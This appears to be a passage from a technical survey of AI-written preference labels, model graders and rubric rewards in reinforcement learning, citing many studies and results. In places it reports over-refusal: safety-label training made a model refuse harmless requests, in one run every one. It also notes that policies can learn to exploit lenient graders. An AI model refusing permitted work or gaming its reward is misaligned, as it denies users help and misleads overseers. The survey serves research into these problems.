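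### Later comparisons by result

The Microsoft study of targeted human labels, by Xu and colleagues, also compared policies trained on different kinds of label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often each policy beat a starting model that had only had supervised fine-tuning:

| Source of labels | Assistant conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
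| People, after a reward model reversed doubtful labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% or 7% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |

On the conversations, neither training on GPT-4o's labels nor training on the original human labels clearly improved the starting model. With about 4,000 test prompts, the 1.8-point gap between the two could be due to chance. Cleaning the human labels made more difference than replacing them with GPT-4o's. Raw human labels may therefore be a weak baseline for judging AI labels.

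Human evaluations of policies trained on such labels remain small. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), the labels were produced by a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Four annotators compared the resulting policies with others, including policies trained on 50,000 original labels. With one of the two training methods, the annotators preferred the policy trained on the probe's labels. But they judged only 250 pairs across six comparisons, or about 42 per comparison if evenly divided, which is enough to detect only a large difference. The paper estimates that a full human evaluation would have taken about 20,000 judgements.

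### Labels without outside supervision

A model that labels preferences has usually learned from human labels or demonstrations during its own post-training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a study led by Anthropic, tried to do without that as well. They used a model that had only been pretrained and searched for a set of labels that made sense together. The score for a set of labels is

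U = α × P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both being marked true. α sets the balance between P and I.

Wen and colleagues use claims about which of two actions is more harmless as an example. One pair of claims compares lying with honesty, and another compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Because contradictions are banned, exactly one claim in each pair can be true. When honesty is labelled more harmless than lying, the model can more easily predict that correct code is labelled more harmless than cheating, so labels that favour both honesty and correct code score highly. Without the ban, the search can end up giving every item the same label, which is easy to predict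 but useless.

The search usually starts with eight random labels. At each step, the model labels one more example or revisits an old one, and a program resolves any contradictions. The search keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

On Alpaca, a public dataset of paired responses, a Llama model trained on these labels picked the more helpful and harmless response 68.0% of the time. It reached 65.5% when trained on human labels and 65.2% when trained on labels from GPT-4o. Four people decided each correct answer by majority vote, while each human training label came from one person. The method therefore beat single, noisy human judgements, which are easier to beat than carefully checked ones.

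Wen and colleagues then tried the method on Claude. They used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 comparisons and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on Anthropic's production human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, perhaps because human labels are more accurate where answers are clearly right or wrong. The scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, not from users or raters.

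*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such results. A set of labels to which a pretrained model assigns a high probability as a whole is simple relative to what the model has learned from text, and favouring simple patterns guards against fitting noise. This also implies that the method can bring out a standard the model already associates with the task, but not one specific to one person's taste. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, the method did no better than guessing.

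### From agreement to replacement

Developers often justify AI labels by their rate of agreement with human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as substituting a model's probability of preferring a response for people's probability of preferring it. The rate of agreement alone doesn't determine whether this substitution is safe.

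The argument assumes that models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. This looks true for summaries. Lee and colleagues report 78% agreement between PaLM 2 and human labels, compared with an earlier estimate of 73% to 77% between people. If all pairs are equally hard, as in the calculation for OpenAI's contractors, one rater picks the more popular summary about 85% of the time and the model about 90%, so the model would predict the majority's choice better than one rater. However, the 78% figure covers only pairs on which the human rater had a strong preference, and those are probably easier. Agreement was only 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness, even with the best instructions Lee and colleagues found.

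An average agreement rate also doesn't show which cases the model and humans agree on. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, three model judges compared pairs of corrections. Their majority label matched the human consensus in 77.4% of cases when the judges were unanimous, but in only 57.9% when they split two to one. Discarding the split cases, as the study did, raises the agreement rate of the remaining labels but leaves the policy with no guidance on the difficult cases.

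A model can prefer the same responses as most people but prefer them more or less strongly. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the model's preference probabilities and people's. Suppose people split 55 to 45 in favour of a formal tone and a model chooses it 95% of the time. The model agrees with the majority, but training on its labels would produce a score difference of 2.94, compared with 0.20 for human labels. A policy trained on the model's labels would therefore favour a formal tone much more strongly than people do.

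It also matters which labels are wrong, not just how many. Wen and colleagues compared their labels with correct labels that they had randomly altered to make both sets equally accurate. The model learned substantially more from the labels their search had found. The pattern of errors helped there, but the stock phrases in Anthropic's overtrained assistant show that consistent preferences can also do damage. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish helpful patterns from harmful ones.

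Closer agreement with human labels doesn't reliably produce a better policy either. When Lee and colleagues replaced the largest PaLM 2 labeller with the smallest, agreement with people on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7%, but the resulting policy still beat the starting model 59% of the time at equal length, the same as before. In another experiment, better instructions raised agreement by only 1.9 points, and raters preferred the resulting summaries 55% of the time at equal length. The reward model behind the preferred summaries was less accurate at predicting human choices, at 74.2% compared with 77.9%. Developers therefore need trials of finished policies to justify replacing human labels. Those trials support doing so for summaries and ordinary helpful dialogue with small models, but they provide little evidence about specialist work. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human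 experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

Human choices are not always the right target. Wen and colleagues asked people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, and they were right 60% of the time. Labels from the pretrained model produced 80% accuracy. A labeller that agreed perfectly with those people would have been right only 60% of the time. Disagreeing with people can therefore be an improvement on questions of fact, though there may be no standard other than human choices on questions of preference.

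Even where AI labels work well, developers still need human labels to measure agreement, and the labelling model's judgement may depend on earlier human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that human data from GPT-4o's training may have limited its labels on Alpaca, since those labels worked no better than single human judgements. Their method needs no human labels, but they still expect people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended. For that check they suggest methods such as model-written critiques, a form of assisted rating.

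## Model graders that supply the reward during reinforcement learning

Stored preference labels affect the policy only through a reward model, and the labels stay the same while the policy changes. After enough training, the policy may write responses unlike any in the labelled data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A model grader can instead judge each new response as the policy produces it, and the training program uses the score immediately.

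Reinforcement learning requires many scores from the grader. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on cheaper rewards for agents, gives the example of a production-sized run with 32 tasks per training step, eight attempts at each task, and a score for every turn within an attempt. That comes to about 1,500 scores per step and 770,000 over 500 steps. By comparison, OpenAI's contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts for the whole of InstructGPT.

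A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt. It calculates an advantage for each response:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the response's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four responses score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely. If the grader gives all four a 6, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so a useful grader has to distinguish good responses from slightly better ones.

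### Four designs

Developers can combine these designs, for example by giving a policy text to a grader that reasons.

| Design | How it produces a reward | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Outputs one number, with no written reasoning | Usually the preference labels it learns from |
| Prompted grader with a policy text | Applies written rules to the response | The rules, and labelled examples for testing the grader |
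| Generative reward model | Writes out its reasoning, then gives a score or choice | Training labels, or checks on the model that writes them |
| Grader with a reference answer | Decides whether the response matches a known answer | Reference answers, or checks on them |

A scalar reward model, the kind OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is a language model with its last layer changed to output a number instead of the next word. The other three designs can still generate text. A developer can change a prompted grader's standard by editing its instructions, as with AI-written labels.

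### Rule-Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early OpenAI system of prompted graders. OpenAI wanted a chatbot that refused harmful requests without lecturing the user and answered harmless ones, but it had struggled to get human annotators to label responses the way it wanted. For instance, when ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

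People first wrote a policy that defined unsafe requests and matched each type of request to a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal or a full answer. Researchers then broke the policy down into propositions, which are simple true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They had noticed that language models were more accurate on narrow questions like these than when rating a response against a whole policy.

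A grader model answers yes or no to each proposition. The program uses the probabilities of those two words to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. It also combines propositions into broader classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable" and calculates a probability for each class. To tune the grader's instructions, researchers labelled 518 responses by hand. On these, the largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, was right 93.6% of the time and the next largest 74.8%.

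The total reward adds these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human judgements of helpfulness:

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_rm is the reward model's score, each φ is one of the probabilities, and each w is the weight on that probability. The number of probabilities ranges from 18 to 23, depending on the type of response the policy calls for.

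OpenAI fitted the weights on synthetic data. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses of known quality, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The fitting procedure minimises this loss, averaged over pairs of responses:

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero only when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the reward model gives a polite refusal 1.0 and a preachy one 1.2, so the loss is 1.2. The grader estimates the probability of judgmental language at 0.05 for the polite refusal and 0.90 for the preachy one. With a weight of −2 on that proposition, the totals become 0.9 and −0.6. The polite refusal now scores 1.5 points higher, so the loss is zero. Because there are so few weights, a laptop can fit them in minutes, and about 300 prompts per category were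 enough.

Researchers compared the finished models without knowing which was which:

| Training data | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusals | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The model trained on human safety labels was the safest, but it refused far more harmless requests than the model trained with the rules, which had the higher combined score.

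The first model trained on the human labels refused every harmless request in OpenAI's test set, because the data contained too few low-rated examples of such refusals. OpenAI corrected the data before the final comparison, but some of the problem may have remained. The rules beat this particular set of human labels on this balance, but they might not beat a better one.

### Graders that see the safety policy

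OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to follow its safety policies. The grader receives the policy text instead of a list of yes-or-no questions.

OpenAI began with a model trained only to be helpful. It gave the model each prompt with the relevant part of the safety policy and had it reason about the policy before answering. A reward model with access to the same policy filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the policy text from the remaining examples and fine-tuned the model on them, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. During reinforcement learning, the same reward model scored new responses, again with access to the policy.

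People wrote the policy, but the method needed no human-labelled answers or reasoning. OpenAI's announcement reports safety results for the finished models but not how often the grader agreed with people. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a remaining fault came from the policy's wording or from how the grader applied it.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the grader rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two reward models that score the final response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for compliance with the safety policy (s). The reward is their product:

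r = h × s

If a user asks how car thieves work, a detailed guide might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.09. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview of well-known methods might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, a safety score of zero always makes the reward zero. In a weighted sum like the one in Rule-Based Rewards, a very helpful answer can make up for a safety violation. OpenAI used both model graders and human reviewers to check the results.

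### Training a grader to reason

A language model can reason about a response without special training, but developers can train it to judge better. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a grader called DeepSeek-GRM. The grader writes principles suited to the prompt, criticises the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10.

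In a preliminary experiment, the quality of the principles affected how accurately a model judged responses. Without principles, Google's Gemma 2 picked the better response in 59.1% of a set of difficult chat comparisons. Its accuracy rose to 64.0% when it first wrote its own principles, and to 68.0% when it used principles from GPT-4o that the researchers had kept only if they led to the right verdict.

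DeepSeek trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as a grader in two stages. First, a larger DeepSeek model judged each example three times. The researchers discarded wrong judgements, along with examples that the larger model got right every time, and fine-tuned the grader on the rest. They then trained the grader with reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. It received a reward of 1 if it gave its highest score to the response that the dataset marked as best, and −1 otherwise. The grader could develop its own reasoning, but the labels in the preference datasets still determined which verdicts counted as right.

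The trained generative grader averaged 69.9 across four groups of benchmark tests, compared with 68.6 for a scalar model built from the same base with compatible data. Repeated judging widened the gap because the generative grader can write different principles on each attempt, while a scalar model always gives the same response the same score. Adding up the scores from 32 attempts raised the grader's average to 71.0, and using a separate scalar model, also with 27 billion parameters, to discard the weaker half of the attempts raised it to 72.8. However, on tests of whether a response was correct, the scalar model scored 66.7 and the generative grader scored 59.8, or 63.2 with 32 filtered attempts.

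*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for generative models. A generative model scored 79.2 on a benchmark, and a scalar model trained on the same labels scored 76.0. A version of the generative model that also learned from model-written explanations and 1.5 million unlabelled pairs scored 85.7.

Most of these tests measure how well a grader ranks stored responses. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning with its grader to future work, partly because generative graders are much slower than scalar ones.

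### Training the grader on the policy's own outputs

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta (2026) evaluated graders by testing the policies trained with them. They call their training method RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

Meta first had the policy write 16 answers to each of a set of maths problems. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B marked each answer as correct or incorrect, which gave 18,774 training examples after balancing. Meta then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, a larger model than the policy, to reason about an answer and predict that mark. The finished grader, which saw no reference answers, supplied the reward as the policy trained on 3,000 problems.

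The table gives the policy's average score on five maths competitions after training with different graders:

| Grader | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2 |
| Best of three scalar reward models (7 billion parameters) | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on a stronger model's answers | 40.4 |
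| Qwen3-32B, trained on a weaker model's answers | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's answers | 43.4 |

The gain of 7.3 points over the best scalar model is partly due to size, since the best grader was more than four times as large. Size can't explain all of it, because the policy also improved more with an untrained copy of itself as the grader than with any of the scalar models. But written reasoning doesn't guarantee a better reward, since the policy averaged only 35.7 with a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the grader, slightly less than with two of the three scalar models.

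Most of the improvement came simply from using a strong reasoning model as the grader. Training the grader on the policy's answers added 1.5 points, with the policy doing better on four of the five competitions and worse on the other. Training the grader on other models' answers seemed to make it slightly less useful than leaving it untrained, even though it became more accurate on new answers from those models. A grader apparently needs training on the kinds of mistakes made by the policy it grades.

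The grader also had to be stronger than the policy. When Meta trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers, its judgements barely improved, and the policy's average score fell from 38.8 to 37.8.

The advantage was smaller on open-ended requests, where Meta used only a prompted grader. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-1.7B had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval of 43.9% when it graded itself and 43.0% when the better scalar model graded it. On creative writing, training with one of the two scalar models gave slightly better results than self-grading. Other language models judged these results.

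### Graders with a reference answer

A reference answer makes grading easier, but the grader may still have to recognise the same answer in a different form. A program can easily match "0.5" with "1/2" but may fail to detect that two long equations are equivalent.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested this by collecting 168 cases in which a checking program and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. People who reviewed the cases sided with o3 in 94% of them and with the program in 6%. These figures don't measure overall accuracy, because the sample left out every case where the two agreed, including any where both were wrong. But reviewing only disagreements uses people's time efficiently when they need to decide which of two graders to trust.

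The choice of grader made little difference in training when the answers were simple, and a great deal when they were complex. The policy here was Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 13.3 on average before training:

| Grader | After training on simple answers | After training on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small model trained to compare answers | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

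Training with the small model as the grader left the policy worse than it was at the start. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that even a slightly imperfect grader can do serious damage, although this one was wrong in 17% of the audited cases. It also tended to accept wrong answers, which a policy can learn to exploit. About 17% of the answers it accepted in the audit were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

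A more accurate grader doesn't always produce a better policy. In the RLLM experiments, reference answers made the trained 32-billion-parameter grader about 10 percentage points more accurate, but the policy's average score was 43.2 with them and 43.4 without them.

An audit of verdicts can also miss faulty reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, warns that generative graders can reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. For example, a grader might choose the careful answer about ibuprofen because it is longer, and later reward a long answer that leaves out the warning about blood pressure. The study therefore also measures how closely a grader's reasoning matches human judgement.

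### Turning comparisons into rewards

Generative graders are often better at comparing responses than at scoring them, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. One solution is to compare each response with a fixed alternative and use the probability that the grader prefers the response as the reward. As with soft labels, this works poorly when the grader reasons before choosing.

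In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model and a generative one on the same preference data. The generative model was much better at ranking responses, but most of its advantage disappeared when its probabilities served as rewards. The researchers then had the generative model compare the policy's responses with each other, and rewarded each response according to how many comparisons it won. If the model's preferences form a cycle, the method drops the preference with the least support from repeated judgements. Rewards based on rankings raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval from 35.8% to 41.3%.

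Comparing responses takes more grader calls than scoring each one separately. For eight responses, separate scoring takes 8 calls, comparing one randomly chosen response with each of the others in both orders takes 14, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. When Meta tried all three methods with Qwen3-1.7B, the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval were 40.1%, 41.0% and 43.9% respectively, so most of the gain came from comparing every pair.

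### The cost of a grader that reasons

A generative grader writes out hundreds of words of reasoning before it gives a verdict. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites one comparison in which a generative grader produced about 900 tokens per judgement and a simpler model produced only one. In two other tests, generative graders took about five times as long as scalar graders, which output only a score.

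The effect on total training time can be much smaller, because the policy's own computation also takes time. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) reports two runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy that were identical except that only one used a model grader. The grader added 22.6% to the training time, or 2 hours and 10 minutes. Each call took 5 to 7 seconds, but much of the grading ran alongside other work.

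Scoring every step of an agent's work takes more compute. *PAIR* estimates that a language model would take about 2.8 GPU-hours to produce 20,000 scores. At that rate, the 770,000 scores in the production-sized example would take about 108 GPU-hours. The paper proposes replacing the grader with probes that use internal activity the model has already computed, which would produce the 20,000 scores in a few seconds.

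Developers can also keep the grader and spend less time waiting for it. *SeekJudge* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, describes a system that starts grading while the agents are still working. *Think Twice* (2025) recommends separating grading from policy updates, so that training can continue while the grader reasons. Both methods run grading alongside other work, but the developer still pays for the computation.

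To reduce the computation itself, the survey suggests using a scalar model to sort most responses and calling the generative grader only for uncertain, important or top-ranked ones. This saves money only if the scalar model can tell which cases need a closer look. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) instead shortens the grader's reasoning by compressing it into fewer internal steps that the grader doesn't write out as text. Each step takes about as long as generating a word, so the time saved comes from using fewer steps. But people can read the reasoning only after a separate process translates it back into words, which makes errors harder to audit.

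## Criteria written by people and scored by models

A grader that reasons before it scores still needs a standard to judge by. A rubric provides one for a single prompt, as a list of weighted criteria. People write the criteria, often before any response exists, and a model marks each one as met or not. A rubric can therefore specify what the answer to a particular question should contain, which a policy text covering a whole class of requests can't do.

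### From a checklist to a reward

For the question about ibuprofen, a doctor might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 |
| Asks which blood pressure tablet the user takes | 3 |
| Suggests another way to relieve the pain | 2 |
| Promises that a few days of ibuprofen will be fine | −4 |

The usual formula is:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

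The positive weights add up to 10. A response that gives the warning and suggests an alternative, but also makes the promise, scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. One that gives the warning and asks about the tablet scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. The best possible score is 1 and the worst is −0.4.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewords each penalty as something to avoid and gives it a positive weight, so the two responses would score 7/14 = 0.5 and 12/14 = 0.86. The choice makes no difference under GRPO, because the rewording shifts and rescales every score for a prompt in the same way, and the advantage calculation removes both changes.

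Mixing the two conventions causes trouble. Gunjal and colleagues give two sample rubrics, each with one criterion weighted −1. One of these criteria describes a fault, so the deduction makes sense. The other says that the answer "must not" make a certain mistake, so the formula would deduct a point from an answer that avoided it.

The wording of a criterion also matters because the grader may see little else. In Rubricon, the grader sees one criterion and the response, but not the original prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, therefore tell the model that drafts their rubrics to put the answer in the criterion. For example, "Mentions the capital city of Canada" is too vague, but a criterion that names Ottawa works. They also ask for one fact per criterion and suggest that a response should fail about half the criteria.

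Checking responses against criteria can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-checked criteria each. Grading about 12,800 responses cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent each.

Developers can use rubrics even where a program can check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise maths solutions for bad reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

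### What rubrics add to a plain rating

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. OpenAI models wrote the criteria using a reference answer. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, one criterion required the correct formula. Another required the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours, well below the 780 that the formula gives, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous.

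"Rubrics as Rewards" tested two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the first, a grader marked each criterion separately and a program combined the marks. In the second, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall. Compared with a grader that gave a rating without a rubric, it raised the policy's score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

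The grader without a rubric also had no reference answer, which accounts for part of the difference. A smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts helps to separate the two:

| What the grader had | Policy's score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
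| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using a reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, and using a rubric alone raised it by 8.1. Turning the reference answer into a rubric raised the score by 4.2 points more than using the answer alone. HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, so it may favour policies trained on them, but the science test does not have this weakness.

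The exact weights seem to matter less than what the criteria cover. In another test, policies scored 37.2% with full rubrics, 38.8% without the labels marking some criteria as more important, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Using one general list of criteria for every prompt also did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

### Telling excellent responses apart

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward has to be most accurate among the best responses. This follows from the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The best balance between reward and this penalty comes from multiplying each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the original policy's responses have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and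 β is 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the tenth that the grader scored highest. Confusing good responses with excellent ones therefore affects the trained policy's output much more than confusing bad responses with mediocre ones.

Excellent responses are rare in the policy's own output, so the researchers took examples from stronger models. An ordinary reward model trained on a modest number of such examples may learn their style instead of their substance. A rubric limits the reward to stated qualities, but two strong responses can easily meet the same criteria and tie.

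To break ties between responses, GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring responses to a prompt, identified what made one better, and added that as a criterion to the rubric. In one medical case, two responses had tied, although only one mentioned urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 broke the tie by adding a criterion that required this imaging.

The table shows results for policies trained on health questions. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1. The last two columns cover a separate sample of prompts and show how often the response GPT-4.1 preferred got the higher rubric score, with ties counted as wrong.

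| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy on strong responses | Accuracy on weak responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| After comparing one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| After comparing one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| After comparing four pairs from a stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
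| After comparing four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refinement helped most on strong responses, where accuracy rose by up to 9 points, but scoring with the refined rubrics still failed to identify the better of two strong responses more than half the time. Reinforcement learning with unrefined rubrics was not worth the extra effort, since fine-tuning the same policy on a stronger model's answers gave a win rate of 25.8%. In longer runs, policies trained on unrefined rubrics improved briefly and then got much worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains far longer.

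The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, so that the two roles wouldn't differ in taste. The HealthBench scores are better evidence than the win rates that the policies improved, because they rely on physicians' criteria.

### Criteria extracted from written comments

A rubric's author has to predict what will matter. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, avoids this by starting with comments people had already written about responses. The comments came from a public dataset with 40,821 prompts, two responses to each prompt, and up to three people's comments on each response.

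A DeepSeek model turned each comment into short principles with yes-or-no answers. For example, a complaint that some code lacked explanatory notes became "includes inline comments: no". The model had to quote the words that supported each answer, and a program discarded principles whose quotation did not appear in the comment. The researchers also dropped answers of "partially" and kept a principle only if all the annotators for a response had made a similar point. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and removing duplicates left 33,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of these against the original comments, and at least two of the three agreed with 88.9%.

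NVIDIA then trained a reward model to answer yes or no, given a prompt, a response and a principle. The reward is

r = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39.

This model scored 76.3 on JudgeBench, which tests whether graders can recognise correct answers to hard questions. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses scored 68.9. But the researchers gave their model the principle that worked best for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, its score fell to 70.9, so most of its advantage depended on choosing the right principle.

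NVIDIA also trained a version that reasons before answering and used it to grade Qwen3-32B's outputs during training. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. NVIDIA did not train a comparable policy with the Bradley–Terry model, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the principles.

### Who writes the criteria

Expert rubrics are expensive, and writing a large collection can take hundreds of physicians or bankers. A developer can instead have a model write the rubrics, or draft them for experts to correct.

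Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured the difference in quality. They gathered 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, often because the worse response is longer or better formatted. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Several models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human one:

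| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Some graders scored lower because the pairs were chosen to mislead them, so the table overstates how badly they would do on ordinary pairs. But the same grader scored 22 to 28 points higher with a human rubric than with its own, so its main weakness was choosing criteria. Generating up to 32 rubrics instead of four did not help.

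One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded a response that asked for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that assumed a rate of 3%. Across five methods of generating rubrics, between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the human-written ones, and the best method recovered only 54% of the human-written criteria.

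Rubrics written by people did not eliminate errors either. In one case, the grader found that both responses failed a mandatory requirement, then chose the one that met more of the other criteria.

Models write better rubrics when they see sample responses as well as the prompt. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench. Its accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric, 42.9% with a rubric it wrote from the prompt alone, and 66.8% with a rubric it wrote after also seeing eight sample responses.

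Meta's full method, called RRD, reached 73.3% accuracy. It splits any criterion that more than two of the sample responses meet into narrower ones, and removes criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. It also gives less weight to criteria that responses tend to meet together. Otherwise, a rubric with separate entries for warmth, empathy and reassurance would count much the same quality three times. But half of the sample responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accuracy was 62.3% when GPT-4o was given only its own responses. Much of the improvement therefore came from including another strong model's responses.

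Rubricon, from the company Handshake AI, takes a similar approach. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and the system tests each criterion on responses from a stronger and a weaker model. A criterion's edge is the share of the stronger model's responses that meet it minus the share of the weaker model's. If those shares are 80% and 33%, the edge is 0.47. The system keeps the draft with the highest average edge and then looks for gaps in it. For example, it writes a deliberately bad response whose faults the rubric might miss, has a separate reviewer list the faults, and turns those faults into criteria. Finally, it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could satisfy.

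Tkachenko and colleagues used these rubrics and expert ones to rank eight models' responses to the same tasks. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.428 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for RRD. A correlation of 0.43 means, very roughly, that the two rubrics order 65% of pairs of responses the same way. Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the expert rubrics. The researchers left out one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the expert criteria were vague or inconsistent.

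They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and scored its responses to 500 others against physicians' criteria. The model trained with Rubricon scored 4.5% higher than one trained with RRD's rubrics (about 0.03 on a scale with a maximum of 1) and 20.5% higher than the starting model. The experiment did not include a model trained on the physicians' rubrics, so it can't show how close Rubricon comes to replacing them. Rubricon also depended on human help here, since it used an example response written by an expert for each prompt.

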